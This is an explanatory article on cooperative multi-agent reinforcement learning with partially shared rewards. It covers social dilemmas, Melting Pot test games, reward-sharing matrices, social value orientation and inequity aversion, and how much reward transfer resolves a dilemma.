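# Cooperative multi-agent learning with partially shared reward functions

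## Learning agents and the range from shared to opposed rewards

Cooperative multi-agent learning is a branch of machine learning that studies several programs, called agents, learning at the same time in an environment where they can do better together than apart. Most of the work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and over many trials shifts toward the actions that brought more reward. The designer has to decide what earns reward and, when there are several agents, whose success counts toward whose reward. One option is to give every agent the same reward, based on the group's total result. Another is to reward each agent only for its own result. A partially shared reward combines these by rewarding an agent partly for what it achieves itself and partly for how well some or all of the others do.

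Researchers study partially shared rewards because both extremes have well-known problems. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains that when a whole team receives a single reward, an agent cannot tell whether its own action or a teammate's produced it, which is called the credit assignment problem. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, but they create games with many poor outcomes in which learning can get stuck.

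It helps to ask separately whether the agents' interests agree, whether they learn to coordinate, and whether the result is good for people outside the group. The members of a price-fixing cartel have shared interests and coordinate well, but the result is bad for their customers. Well-meaning strangers carrying a sofa down a staircase may fail only at coordinating.

### The Markov game and the independent learner

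The usual model is the Markov game, which has a fixed number of agents and a set of possible states of the world. At each step, every agent picks an action. The current state and all the agents' actions determine the probability of each possible next state and a separate reward for each agent. ("Markov" means that only the current state and actions matter, not earlier ones.) Usually an agent sees only part of the state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Today the policy is almost always a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action.

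An agent tries to maximise its return, the total of its rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_i = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, r_{i,t}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. This discounting matters a good deal in games where a greedy act does its damage late.

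Policy-gradient methods improve the policy directly. The agent plays for a while, and for each action it took, the learning algorithm estimates the advantage, meaning how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. It then adjusts the network's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained their agents this way, but replaced the reward from the environment with a "subjective" reward that also depended on what the other players were earning. They left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The reward enters the update only through the advantage, so changing the reward, as reward sharing does, changes which behaviour the algorithm reinforces.

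In independent learning, each agent runs this procedure by itself and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This takes less computation than learning about joint actions directly, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Seven agents with eight actions each have about two million joint actions at every step. But the other agents are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing, and an advantage estimated against the neighbours' old policies may be wrong against their new ones.

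Two standards help in judging the outcome of learning. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. This makes it a natural place for self-interested learners to settle, though they are not guaranteed to reach one. Social welfare is the sum of all agents' original rewards, before any sharing. It is calculated before sharing because giving every agent a bonus for the other agents' apples would raise the total even if there were no more apples.

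### From identical to opposed rewards

Markov games range from fully shared to fully opposed rewards. At one end, all agents have the same reward function, so whatever is best for one is best for all. At the other, the rewards always sum to zero, so in a two-player game such as chess, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. With three or more players, the opposition is less complete, because two of them can still gain together at another's expense. Games between these extremes are called mixed-motive or general-sum, and they include most situations of practical interest. Rewards can partly conflict for different reasons, and the reason affects what anyone can do about the conflict.

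Sometimes a task rewards each agent separately, but the designer adds some of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own during training because this seems likely to help them learn better behaviour. The designer can choose the proportions, change them partway through training, or remove the added rewards at the end.

In other cases, the task's own reward has a shared part and a private part. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built a hunting game of this kind, called Wolfpack. Two wolves chase a prey, and when either touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Both wolves therefore benefit from hunting together. But a wolf outside the radius gets nothing from its partner's capture, and a wolf that captures the prey alone still gets the smaller reward.

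Rewards can also overlap because separate people designed the agents with similar but not identical goals, so no single designer sets the degree of sharing. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars from competing manufacturers. All the cars benefit if nobody crashes, but none has a particular stake in a rival's passengers arriving on time.

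The game Allelopathic Harvest is a measurable example of this sort of partial agreement. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) describes a field of 348 berry plants, divided equally at the start among red, green and blue, where sixteen players can replant unripe berries in another colour. A berry ripens faster the more berries of its colour there are. Eight players earn 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other eight earn 2 for green and 1 for any other. At the published ripening rates, a field of one colour yields three times as many ripe berries as an even mixture. If players eat whatever ripens, even those who prefer another colour earn about 2.25 times as much in the single-colour field as in the mixed one. So all the players should want a single colour and disagree only about which, though each also has a reason to leave the planting to others.

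### Defecting and missing each other

Agents with partly shared rewards can go wrong in two different ways. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of one. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is the reward for the player choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
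| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting yields 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better either way, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, with a social welfare of 2 compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. The four payoffs are usually called temptation (5), reward for mutual cooperation (3), punishment for mutual defection (1), and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). The exact values vary between papers, and Leibo and colleagues (2017) set the temptation at 4, but this doesn't affect the argument.

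This is an example of a social dilemma, in which each agent can gain by defecting, although all of them prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Making the agents better at reasoning does not remove the problem, because it comes from their incentives. Even a perfect reasoner with these payoffs will defect if the game is played only once.

The Stag Hunt can go wrong for a different reason. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both go after it, and each can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who is sure the partner will go after the stag does best to join in. But a hunter who goes after the stag while the partner hunts hares gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. Both hunters prefer the first, but they may end up in the second because neither is sure of the other. This coordination problem can arise even when the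 rewards are identical, as when drivers have to settle on one side of the road.

Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if players have a motive to defect out of greed (exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with one) or fear (mutual defection beats being exploited). Fear alone is enough, so the Stag Hunt qualifies. A narrower sense of the term, in which defecting pays even against a cooperator, is more useful for thinking about shared rewards, because some change in the rewards can remove the temptation to defect. In the Stag Hunt, the players already agree that hunting the stag together is best, so it is not clear that aligning their rewards further would help.

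The 2017 work also largely started the study of these problems with modern learning agents. Leibo and colleagues pointed out that cooperation in real life is a property of a whole policy, which an agent has to learn to carry out, rather than a single action it can choose. They named Markov games with this structure sequential social dilemmas.

Their experiments give a good reason to study how agents learn as well as their payoffs. Alongside Wolfpack they used Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out with a beam. They trained peaceful and aggressive policies for Gathering, and pack-hunting and solitary ones for Wolfpack, then played the policies against each other and put the average returns in a two-by-two table. Both games produced tables of the Prisoner's Dilemma type, though some settings of Wolfpack gave a Stag Hunt. When the researchers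 gave the agents larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering but fell in Wolfpack, which could not have been predicted from the payoff tables alone. They argue that a larger network makes the harder skill in each game easier to learn, and that this skill is aiming the beam at a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

### Commons Harvest, Clean Up and Melting Pot

Two games appear often in this literature. In both, players move around a grid, see only the part near them, and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat.

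In Commons Harvest, apples grow in patches, and an eaten apple grows back only if others remain nearby. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.025 with three or more apples within a radius of two squares, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one, and zero with none. The average waits for the three nonzero chances are 40, 200 and 1,000 steps, in episodes that typically last 1,000 steps. A patch never regrows once players strip it bare. A player alone on the map would have no reason to take the last apple of a patch until the episode was nearly over, but when other players are present, they may take any apple the player leaves. Versions of the game have between five and sixteen players. The learning version comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), and later variants put the apples in rooms that one or two players can defend.

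In Clean Up, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, cooperating means doing work that benefits the other players, whereas in Commons Harvest it means holding back from taking something. Apples grow in an orchard, and a river some distance away steadily fills with pollution. The dirtier the river, the slower the apples grow, and past a certain level they stop growing. Players can clean the river only at close range, so they have to leave the orchard to do it, and cleaning earns no reward. The version now in common use has seven players, who can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps.

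Clean Up also contains a coordination problem. According to Agapiou and colleagues, apples grow at the best rate when two players clean at once. Seven players who cared only about the group would still waste most of their effort if they all went to clean the river, so they have to settle who cleans and who eats, or take turns.

A game about a shared resource is a social dilemma only if its payoffs make it one, and experimenters can get this wrong. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) had 540 language-model agents draw on what the instructions described as a common stock. They report that their program granted every request in full, so no agent's withdrawals could affect another agent's outcome, and free-riding was impossible. Hughes and colleagues (2018) tested whether their two games were social dilemmas. They forced some agents to defect, for example by taking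 away their ability to clean, and forced others to show restraint by keeping them out of thinly stocked patches. Then they measured what one more cooperator or one more defector would earn alongside each possible number of cooperators. Both games met the criteria for a social dilemma, and ordinary self-interested learners, trained on their own rewards, failed to reach a good collective result in either.

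Both games now belong to Melting Pot, a suite of test games from DeepMind. The 2021 release had 21 games and more than 80 test scenarios, and the 2022 release has over 50 games and 250 scenarios. In the suite's versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, players walk around collecting "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, and when they meet, their payoffs depend on the mix each is carrying. Researchers may train agents in a game without limit, but the test puts those agents among unfamiliar players, a "background population" that the designers trained separately. The games remain in use, and *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) includes tests in the suite's cooperative mining game. *SocialJax* (2025) is a newer suite devoted to sequential social dilemmas.

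Agapiou and colleagues trained standard algorithms both on individual reward and on the group's average reward, with three runs per game. Averaged over the whole suite, the group-reward agents did worse, which the researchers attribute partly to the credit assignment problem. But in Clean Up, only group-reward agents did significantly better than random play, and they also outperformed individual-reward agents in the open version of Commons Harvest. The researchers did not tune each method carefully and warn against reading the results as a ranking. Still, the results suggest that neither extreme is the right choice everywhere.

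Melting Pot's main measure is the average return of the agents under test, which leaves out whatever the background players earn. A group can therefore score well at the background players' expense. Leibo and colleagues noted this in 2021 and suggested measuring the background players' returns separately, as a hint of how such agents might affect people.

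## Ways of making one agent's reward depend on another's

The most direct way to give agents a stake in each other's results is to replace each agent's reward with a weighted sum of everyone's. If $R_j$ is the original reward of agent $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is its weight in the new reward of agent $i$, then

$$R'_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij} R_j, \qquad \text{or for all agents at once,} \qquad R' = WR$$

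The sharing matrix $W$ has a row for each agent that receives a reward and a column for each agent that earned one. It changes only the game's rewards. Social psychologists in the 1970s similarly distinguished a game's "given matrix", the payoffs set by its rules, from its "effective matrix", the same outcomes as each player values them. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) borrow this distinction in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. Multiplying by $W$ turns the given matrix into the effective matrix.

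Applying a weighted sum to the rewards at every step gives the same result as applying it to the returns at the end, as long as all agents discount at the same rate. The non-linear schemes described later lack this convenient property, so their designers have to work around its absence.

### Special cases of the sharing matrix

A selfish agent has a weight of 1 on its own reward and 0 on every other. With a team reward, every entry of the weight matrix is $1/n$ if the agents receive the average of the group's rewards, or 1 if they receive the sum. The average and the sum give the same incentives, because multiplying a row by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best for that agent. It can still change how fast the agent learns, since larger rewards produce larger updates unless the algorithm rescales them.

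Equal exchange lies between the two. Each agent keeps a fraction $s$ of its own reward, its own share, and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$R'_i = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Setting $s = 1$ gives the selfish case, and $s = 1/n$ gives the team reward. Below $1/n$, an agent gives every other agent's reward more weight than its own, and at $s = 0$ it ignores its own entirely. Every column of the matrix sums to 1, so the exchange divides each reward fully among the agents and the group's total stays the same.

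If agents share rewards only with their neighbours, the matrix has zeros wherever two agents are not connected, and the sum of the new rewards can differ from the sum of the original ones. Suppose one central agent has three neighbours, who are connected only to the centre, and every agent's new reward is half its own and half its neighbours' average. An apple worth 1 then adds 2 to the sum of the new rewards if the central agent eats it, but only two-thirds if one of the others does. The agents would therefore tend to favour feeding the central agent. If each agent instead gives away half of what it earns, in equal parts to its neighbours, the columns sum to 1 again and an apple adds 1 to the total whichever agent eats it.

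With separate teams, the non-zero weights form a block for each team, so an agent's reward does not depend on the rewards of other teams. Some researchers give each agent three weights, one each for its own reward, its team's and everyone's, and call these weights the agent's credo.

### Converting between parameters

Papers use different parameters for the same exchange, so "half" can mean different things. In this table, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of all $n$ agents, and $\bar{R}_{-i}$ is the average reward of all agents except $i$.

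| Parameter | New reward of agent $i$ | Own share $s$ | Value that gives a team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosociality $\alpha$, two agents | $(1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j$ | $1-\alpha$ | $\alpha = 1/2$ |
| Team spirit $\tau$ | $(1-\tau)R_i + \tau\bar{R}$ | $1-\tau(n-1)/n$ | $\tau = 1$ |
| Bonus $k$ on the others' average | $R_i + k\bar{R}_{-i}$ | $1/(1+k)$ | $k = n-1$ |
| Angle $\varphi$, linear form | $\cos\varphi\, R_i + \sin\varphi\, \bar{R}_{-i}$ | $1/(1+\tan\varphi)$ | $\tan\varphi = n-1$ |

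The team-spirit formula has the extra factor because the group average includes the agent's own reward. With two agents, the agent's own reward has a weight of 0.5 when prosociality is 0.5, but 0.75 when team spirit is 0.5. With five agents, the same team spirit gives it a weight of 0.6.

The last two rows first need rescaling so that their weights sum to 1, which leaves the agent's preferences alone.

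### What an exchange does to a two-player game

With two players, it's possible to see exactly which part of a game sharing changes. Let $A$ be the table of payoffs to the first player and $B$ the table for the second. Each is the sum or difference of the same two parts:

$$A = \frac{A+B}{2} + \frac{A-B}{2}, \qquad B = \frac{A+B}{2} - \frac{A-B}{2}$$

In the common part, $(A+B)/2$, both players always receive the same. In the competitive part, $(A-B)/2$, whatever one gains the other loses. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai built a 2013 theory on this split, about what two players should each receive if they can sign binding agreements and pay one another. Putting the exchange formula into it gives

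$$A' = sA + (1-s)B = \frac{A+B}{2} + (2s-1)\,\frac{A-B}{2}$$

So an exchange leaves the common part untouched and multiplies the competitive part by $2s-1$. At $s = 0.75$ half of the competition remains, and at $s = 0.5$ none does. For the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, the first player's payoffs become:

| First player, second player | Common part | Competitive part | $s = 1$ | $s = 0.75$ | $s = 0.5$ |
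|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an own share of 0.5, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. With an own share of 0.75, defecting is still better against a cooperator (3.75 versus 3), but cooperating is now better against a defector (1.25 versus 1). Each player therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other, and the game has two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects. The incentive to defect against a cooperator disappears at an own share between 0.5 and 0.75 that depends on the payoffs.

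If the common part has two equilibria, as in the Stag Hunt, both remain after any exchange. When the own share $s$ is below 0.5, the factor $2s-1$ is negative, so the competition returns with the roles reversed. For example, if there is a single apple that either of two agents could eat, selfish agents both rush for it, while agents with $s = 0$ each leave it for the other, and it may go uneaten.

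With more than two agents, the same algebra works on each agent's distance from the group average:

$$R'_i = \bar{R} + \frac{ns-1}{n-1}\,(R_i - \bar{R})$$

The factor in front of the bracket equals $1-\tau$, so team spirit, $\tau$, is the fraction by which sharing shrinks the differences between the agents' rewards.

### Social value orientation as a weight and as a target

Psychologists use the term social value orientation (SVO) for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists four familiar orientations: maximising one's own result, the collective result, other people's result, or one's lead over them. A typical test question offers either $100 for oneself and $10 for a stranger, or $85 for each. Someone who gives weight $s$ to their own money and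 $1-s$ to the stranger's takes the equal split if $s$ is below five-sixths.

A social value orientation is an angle on a diagram with one's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical. An angle of 0° is individualist, 45° prosocial, 90° altruistic and −45° competitive. The linear form in the table above uses this angle to set the weights on the two rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) adds the weighted sum to the agent's own reward instead of using the sum alone, so the agent's own reward has a larger share than the angle alone would give.

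An angle of 45° gives an agent's own reward the same weight as the average reward of all the others, so it treats everyone equally only when there are two agents. With five agents, its own reward gets a weight of 1/2 and each other agent's gets 1/8. Suppose an agent that cleans a river loses one apple and each of the other four gains half an apple. The group gains one apple overall, so an agent with a team reward should clean, but an agent at 45° should not, because it weighs a loss of 0.5 against a gain of 0.25. To match the team reward, the angle has to be about 76° with five agents and 80.5° with seven.

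McKee and colleagues use the angle differently, as a target for how rewards should turn out:

$$U_i = R_i - c\,\lvert \theta_i^{\text{target}} - \theta_i \rvert, \qquad \theta_i = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar{R}_{-i}}{R_i}\right)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle the agent observes and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty for missing the target. The agent's own reward stays in the formula at full weight. With a 45° target, the agent wants the others to earn as much as it does on average, however large the group. But the angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, not their size, so the penalty is zero whether everyone earns 100 or everyone earns 1. The penalty can also lower an agent's utility when others gain and it loses nothing. Suppose everyone earns 2 and the agent's target is 45°. If the others' rewards then rise to 4 while the agent's stays at 2, the observed angle moves to 63° and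 the agent's utility falls. The same change would raise the utility of an agent with linear weights.

McKee and colleagues tested the target form in Clean Up and in HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest where the apples grow in isolated patches. For each game, they trained four populations of 30 agents at each of three targets, with the same target for every agent in a population. Five agents drawn from a population played each 1,000-step episode. The table gives the average total reward per episode and an equality score, which is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

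| Target angle | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Clean Up total | Clean Up equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The altruists produced by far the most reward but, in HarvestPatch, distributed it least equally. McKee and colleagues explain that some agents have to eat the apples even when every agent wants the others to have them. Most agents came to support the others, while a few specialised in collecting the reward, against their own target. This looks like the reversed competition from the two-player algebra. Populations with mixed targets averaging 75° avoided much of the problem and earned 1,939 in Clean Up.

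The poor result at 45° is harder to interpret. Agents at 45° aim for an equal split, which they can reach by all earning equally little, and this may be why they hardly cleaned. But the researchers chose the penalty strength $c$ by testing populations of altruists, so a different strength might have suited the 45° agents better.

### Guilt and envy

Inequity aversion makes an agent respond to gaps between rewards. The formula comes from economics, and Hughes and colleagues adapted it to learning agents:

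$$U_i = R_i - \frac{a}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(R_j - R_i,\, 0) - \frac{b}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(R_i - R_j,\, 0)$$

An agent receives one penalty, with weight $a$, when others earn more reward than it does, and another, with weight $b$, when it earns more than they do. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these penalties envy and guilt.

No single sharing matrix can reproduce inequity aversion, because the weights depend on who is ahead. An agent ahead of everyone has a utility of $(1-b)R_i + b\bar{R}_{-i}$, which is equal exchange with an own share of $1-b$. An agent behind everyone has a utility of $(1+a)R_i - a\bar{R}_{-i}$, so its utility rises when the others' rewards fall.

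In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a guilt weight of 0.5 with no envy reduces the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 2.5, the same as under equal exchange at $s = 0.5$. But the exploited player still gets 0, because guilt only changes the reward of a player who is ahead. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium and mutual defection remains one, so the game turns into a Stag Hunt. Under equal exchange at 0.5, cooperation would be the better choice whatever the other player did.

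In a Markov game, the formula needs another change. Rewards arrive at different moments, and an agent that has just eaten an apple is ahead of everyone for exactly one step. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

$$e_{j,t} = \gamma\lambda\, e_{j,t-1} + r_{j,t}$$

Here $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly past rewards fade, and every agent can observe everyone's total. (The target angle is also non-linear, and McKee and colleagues smooth the rewards in the same way.) Because past rewards still count, small weights can have a large effect. Suppose the totals fade by 5% a step and an agent well ahead of the rest eats another apple. The apple adds 1 to its lead, then 0.95, then 0.90, and so on, for a sum of 20. At a guilt weight of 0.05, the penalties add up to 1, equal to the reward for the apple. Hughes and colleagues got their best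 results with a guilt weight of 0.05 and an envy weight of 5.

Groups of five agents trained in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, where an agent could also give up 1 unit of reward to take 50 from another. When all five agents had the guilt term in Clean Up, two of them consistently cleaned, and the total return was well above that of selfish learners. Cleaning is the quickest way to reduce guilt in this game, because it grows apples for other agents to eat. Envy did not help, because punishing an agent in the orchard doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

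In Commons Harvest, guilt made only a small difference, but one envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined agents that took too much until they learned restraint. The fines consumed a large part of what the group gained. Guilt avoided this loss, but it worked only if most of the group had it, because selfish agents could easily exploit guilty ones.

Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion works as an early warning. The damage from greed arrives hundreds of steps later, discounted to almost nothing, but the gap in rewards appears at once. To check this, they delayed the guilt and envy signals, and the benefit disappeared. This is good evidence that the timing of the signals matters as well as the incentive.

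Envy also led to destructive behaviour in some small two-player games. In one, a player with half as many apples as its neighbour could press a button to remove the neighbour's uneaten apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples by doing so. Guilty agents gave apples away even when this could only reduce their own supply.

Later results were more mixed. Mohamed and colleagues trained inequity-averse agents like those of Hughes and colleagues with a newer algorithm, and found that a strong guilt penalty in Clean Up stopped them from eating. In Commons Harvest with seven agents, the inequity-averse group ended with an average total reward of −1,935 because its members either fired at one another or almost stopped harvesting. The weights, group size and learning algorithm all seem to matter, and settings that work in one game may fail badly in another.

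*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) estimated a weight for guilt from 40 volunteers, who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery for themselves and a partner and rated their happiness along the way. The weight, estimated at 1.118, measures how much unhappier volunteers were after a partner's bad result when they had made the choice than when the partner had. Agents trained with that weight took the safe option 45.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% for people and 39.8% for agents with a weight of 1. The close match to people may well be luck, because the standard error of the estimate was 7.39, which makes the data compatible with no guilt at all, and each condition had only one training run.

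### Combining altruism with fairness

A linear exchange ignores how rewards are spread, and inequity aversion gives an agent that is behind no reason to help. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper that went online in July 2026, combine the two concerns in one formula:

$$U_i = \Big(\sum_{j} w_{ij}\, R_j^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

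At $\rho = 1$ this is the ordinary sharing matrix. Lowering $\rho$ penalizes inequality more, and as $\rho$ approaches minus infinity, the value depends only on the worst-off agent's reward. For two agents with equal weights, rewards of 9 and 1 are worth 5 at $\rho = 1$, while rewards of 4 and 4 are worth 4. At $\rho = 0.5$ both outcomes are worth 4, and at $\rho = 0.2$ the unequal outcome is worth only about 3.4, while the equal one is still worth 4.

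Wei and colleagues apply the formula to the return from each moment onward, so they don't need fading totals, and an agent that is cleaning now but will eat later doesn't count as poor. Because the formula breaks down for negative numbers, they calculate positive and negative returns separately.

They tested it mainly on pairs of agents in a harder version of Clean Up, where the cleaning beam fails half the time. Each agent had an own share of 0.3, so its partner's return had more than twice the weight of its own, and $\rho$ was 0.2. They compared it with three other rewards in ten training runs each:

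| Reward | Runs where both agents cleaned | Runs where only one cleaned | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism plus fairness | 9 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Team reward | 0 | 10 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0 | 10 | 0.12 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 7 | 0.14 |

In the remaining inequity-averse run, neither agent cleaned. The agents with the team reward cleaned almost as much in total as the altruistic and fair ones, but one agent did all the cleaning and the pair got much less from it. They settled on this poor division of labour even though their interests agreed completely.

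The winning agents gave others' rewards more weight than a team reward does and were also averse to inequality, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Wei and colleagues therefore varied them one at a time. Lowering the own share from 0.9 to 0.1 increased cleaning, although equality fell sharply at the lowest values. Lowering $\rho$ barely changed the amount of cleaning but spread the work and the apples more evenly. In Commons Harvest, pairs with both preferences again did best, at 0.72 per step against 0.58 for the team reward, but this comparison used only one random seed. With five agents in that game, changing $\rho$ between 1 and −1 made no real difference.

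### Sharing without seeing the others' rewards

All of these schemes require an agent to know the others' rewards. A designer can provide this information in a simulation, but rival car manufacturers have no reason to share their cars' rewards. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues proposed that each agent estimate the others' rewards from its own experience.

An agent first learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the same prediction to another agent's observations and actions, which estimates the reward it would have received in the other's place. The estimate goes into an ordinary formula for combining rewards, such as inequity aversion or a bonus based on the others' average reward. Agents still need each other's observations and actions during training, so only the rewards stay private. The estimate is accurate only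 if every agent receives the same reward for the same event.

A further refinement accounts for agents working now for a later benefit. The learner considers both what another agent has earned so far and an estimate of what the learner itself could expect to earn from that agent's current position. Without this estimate, an agent cleaning the river seems poor even though apples are about to grow.

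In each of three games, Mohamed and colleagues tuned every method on three random seeds and then ran it on eight new ones. The first game, Escape Room, has a door that opens only if at least half the agents pull a lever in the same step. An agent that pulls the lever gets a reward of -1, and each agent at the open door gets 10. With five agents, the best possible total reward is 17, while selfish learners never pull the lever and get 0. The best agents using estimated rewards reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards.

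In Clean Up with five agents, those that received a bonus based on the others' true rewards collected the most apples, 1,530 per episode, but the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents with inequity aversion, estimated rewards and the look-ahead collected about 12% less, and each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate a fifth of the apples. They did better than inequity-averse agents with access to the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the true rewards exaggerate the gap between an agent that has just eaten and one that is cleaning.

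Results were less favourable in Commons Harvest. The best method with estimated rewards earned twice the total reward of selfish learners, but agents that saw the true rewards earned more, with nearly all the extra going to one agent. The estimates were least accurate in this game, where the large penalties from the beam dominated what the agents learned to predict.

The method's estimates can go into the reward, as in the other schemes, or directly into the advantage that weights each policy update. Inequity aversion worked only in the reward. A plain bonus for the others' success generally did better in the advantage, where it also kept working when agents could see only the part of the map around them. With that restricted view, inequity aversion in the reward collapsed, because the look-ahead estimated other agents' prospects from a small window and produced false gaps between agents.

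The researchers also broke the assumption that everyone values the same things by making an apple worth 2 to two of the five Clean Up agents, so the agents' estimates of each other's rewards were wrong. The total reward still stayed close to that of agents with access to the true rewards, and the lowest-earning agent did better. Neither kind of agent learned to leave more apples for those who valued them most.

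## How much sharing a social dilemma needs

If sharing rewards can remove the temptation to defect, a designer will want to know how much sharing is enough. Sharing more than necessary has costs. An agent whose reward comes mostly from others has a harder time learning what its own actions did, and rival owners may refuse to give so much away. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, answer the question with a number they call the self-interest level of a game. It is the largest own share at which every agent still does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting, whatever the others do:

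$$s^* = \max\{\, s : R'_i(C, a_{-i}) \ge R'_i(D, a_{-i}) \text{ for every agent } i \text{ and all } a_{-i} \,\}$$

Here $R'_i$ is the agent's reward after equal exchange, $C$ and $D$ are cooperating and defecting, and $a_{-i}$ is the actions of everyone else. A high $s^*$ means a little sharing is enough.

Every social dilemma has such a level if cooperating always raises the group's total, a condition that Willis and colleagues include in their definition. When each agent's own share is $1/n$, all agents receive the same team reward, so whatever raises the total is also best for each agent. The level is therefore between $1/n$ and 1. Repeating the game a known number of times does not change the level for perfectly rational agents, because the last round is an ordinary single game, and once its result is settled, the same reasoning applies to the round before.

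### Two thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used so far (5, 3, 1 and 0), cooperating with a cooperator yields 3. Defecting yields $5s$, because the defector keeps a fraction $s$ of its 5 and the partner's payoff is 0, so cooperating is better if $s$ is below 0.6. Against a defector, cooperating yields $5(1-s)$, the agent's share of the defector's 5, while defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better if $s$ is below 0.8. Both conditions have to hold, so $s^* = 0.6$.

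| Own share | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Defect | Defect | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Defect | Cooperate | Chicken |
| Below 0.6 | Cooperate | Cooperate | No dilemma |

In the previous section, an own share of 0.75 turned the dilemma into Chicken, a game named after two drivers heading straight at each other, each of whom wants to swerve only if the other doesn't. It has two equilibria in which only one agent cooperates. At an own share of 0.7, the original rewards in either equilibrium total 5, compared with 2 for mutual defection and 6 for mutual cooperation. After the exchange, the cooperator has 1.5 and the defector 3.5, so each would like the other to be the cooperator. Partial sharing has made the pair better off, but they now have a coordination problem. If they can't settle who cooperates, they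 may end up in a third equilibrium, in which each cooperates half the time. Both then defect in a quarter of the games, and the average total is 4.5.

The middle range need not be Chicken. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, give both thresholds for any two-player game of this type, as the weight $1-s$ an agent must put on the other's payoff:

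$$\text{against a cooperator: } \frac{T-R}{T-S}, \qquad \text{against a defector: } \frac{P-S}{T-S}$$

The letters stand for the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoffs. The first numerator is what an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator, and the second is what it loses by cooperating alone. The middle range is Chicken if the first is larger, as in the example, but if the second is larger, the two thresholds change places and the middle range is a Stag Hunt. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, for instance, the Stag Hunt lies between 0.6 and 0.8. An agent there does best to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the thresholds coincide at 0.75 and there is no middle range.

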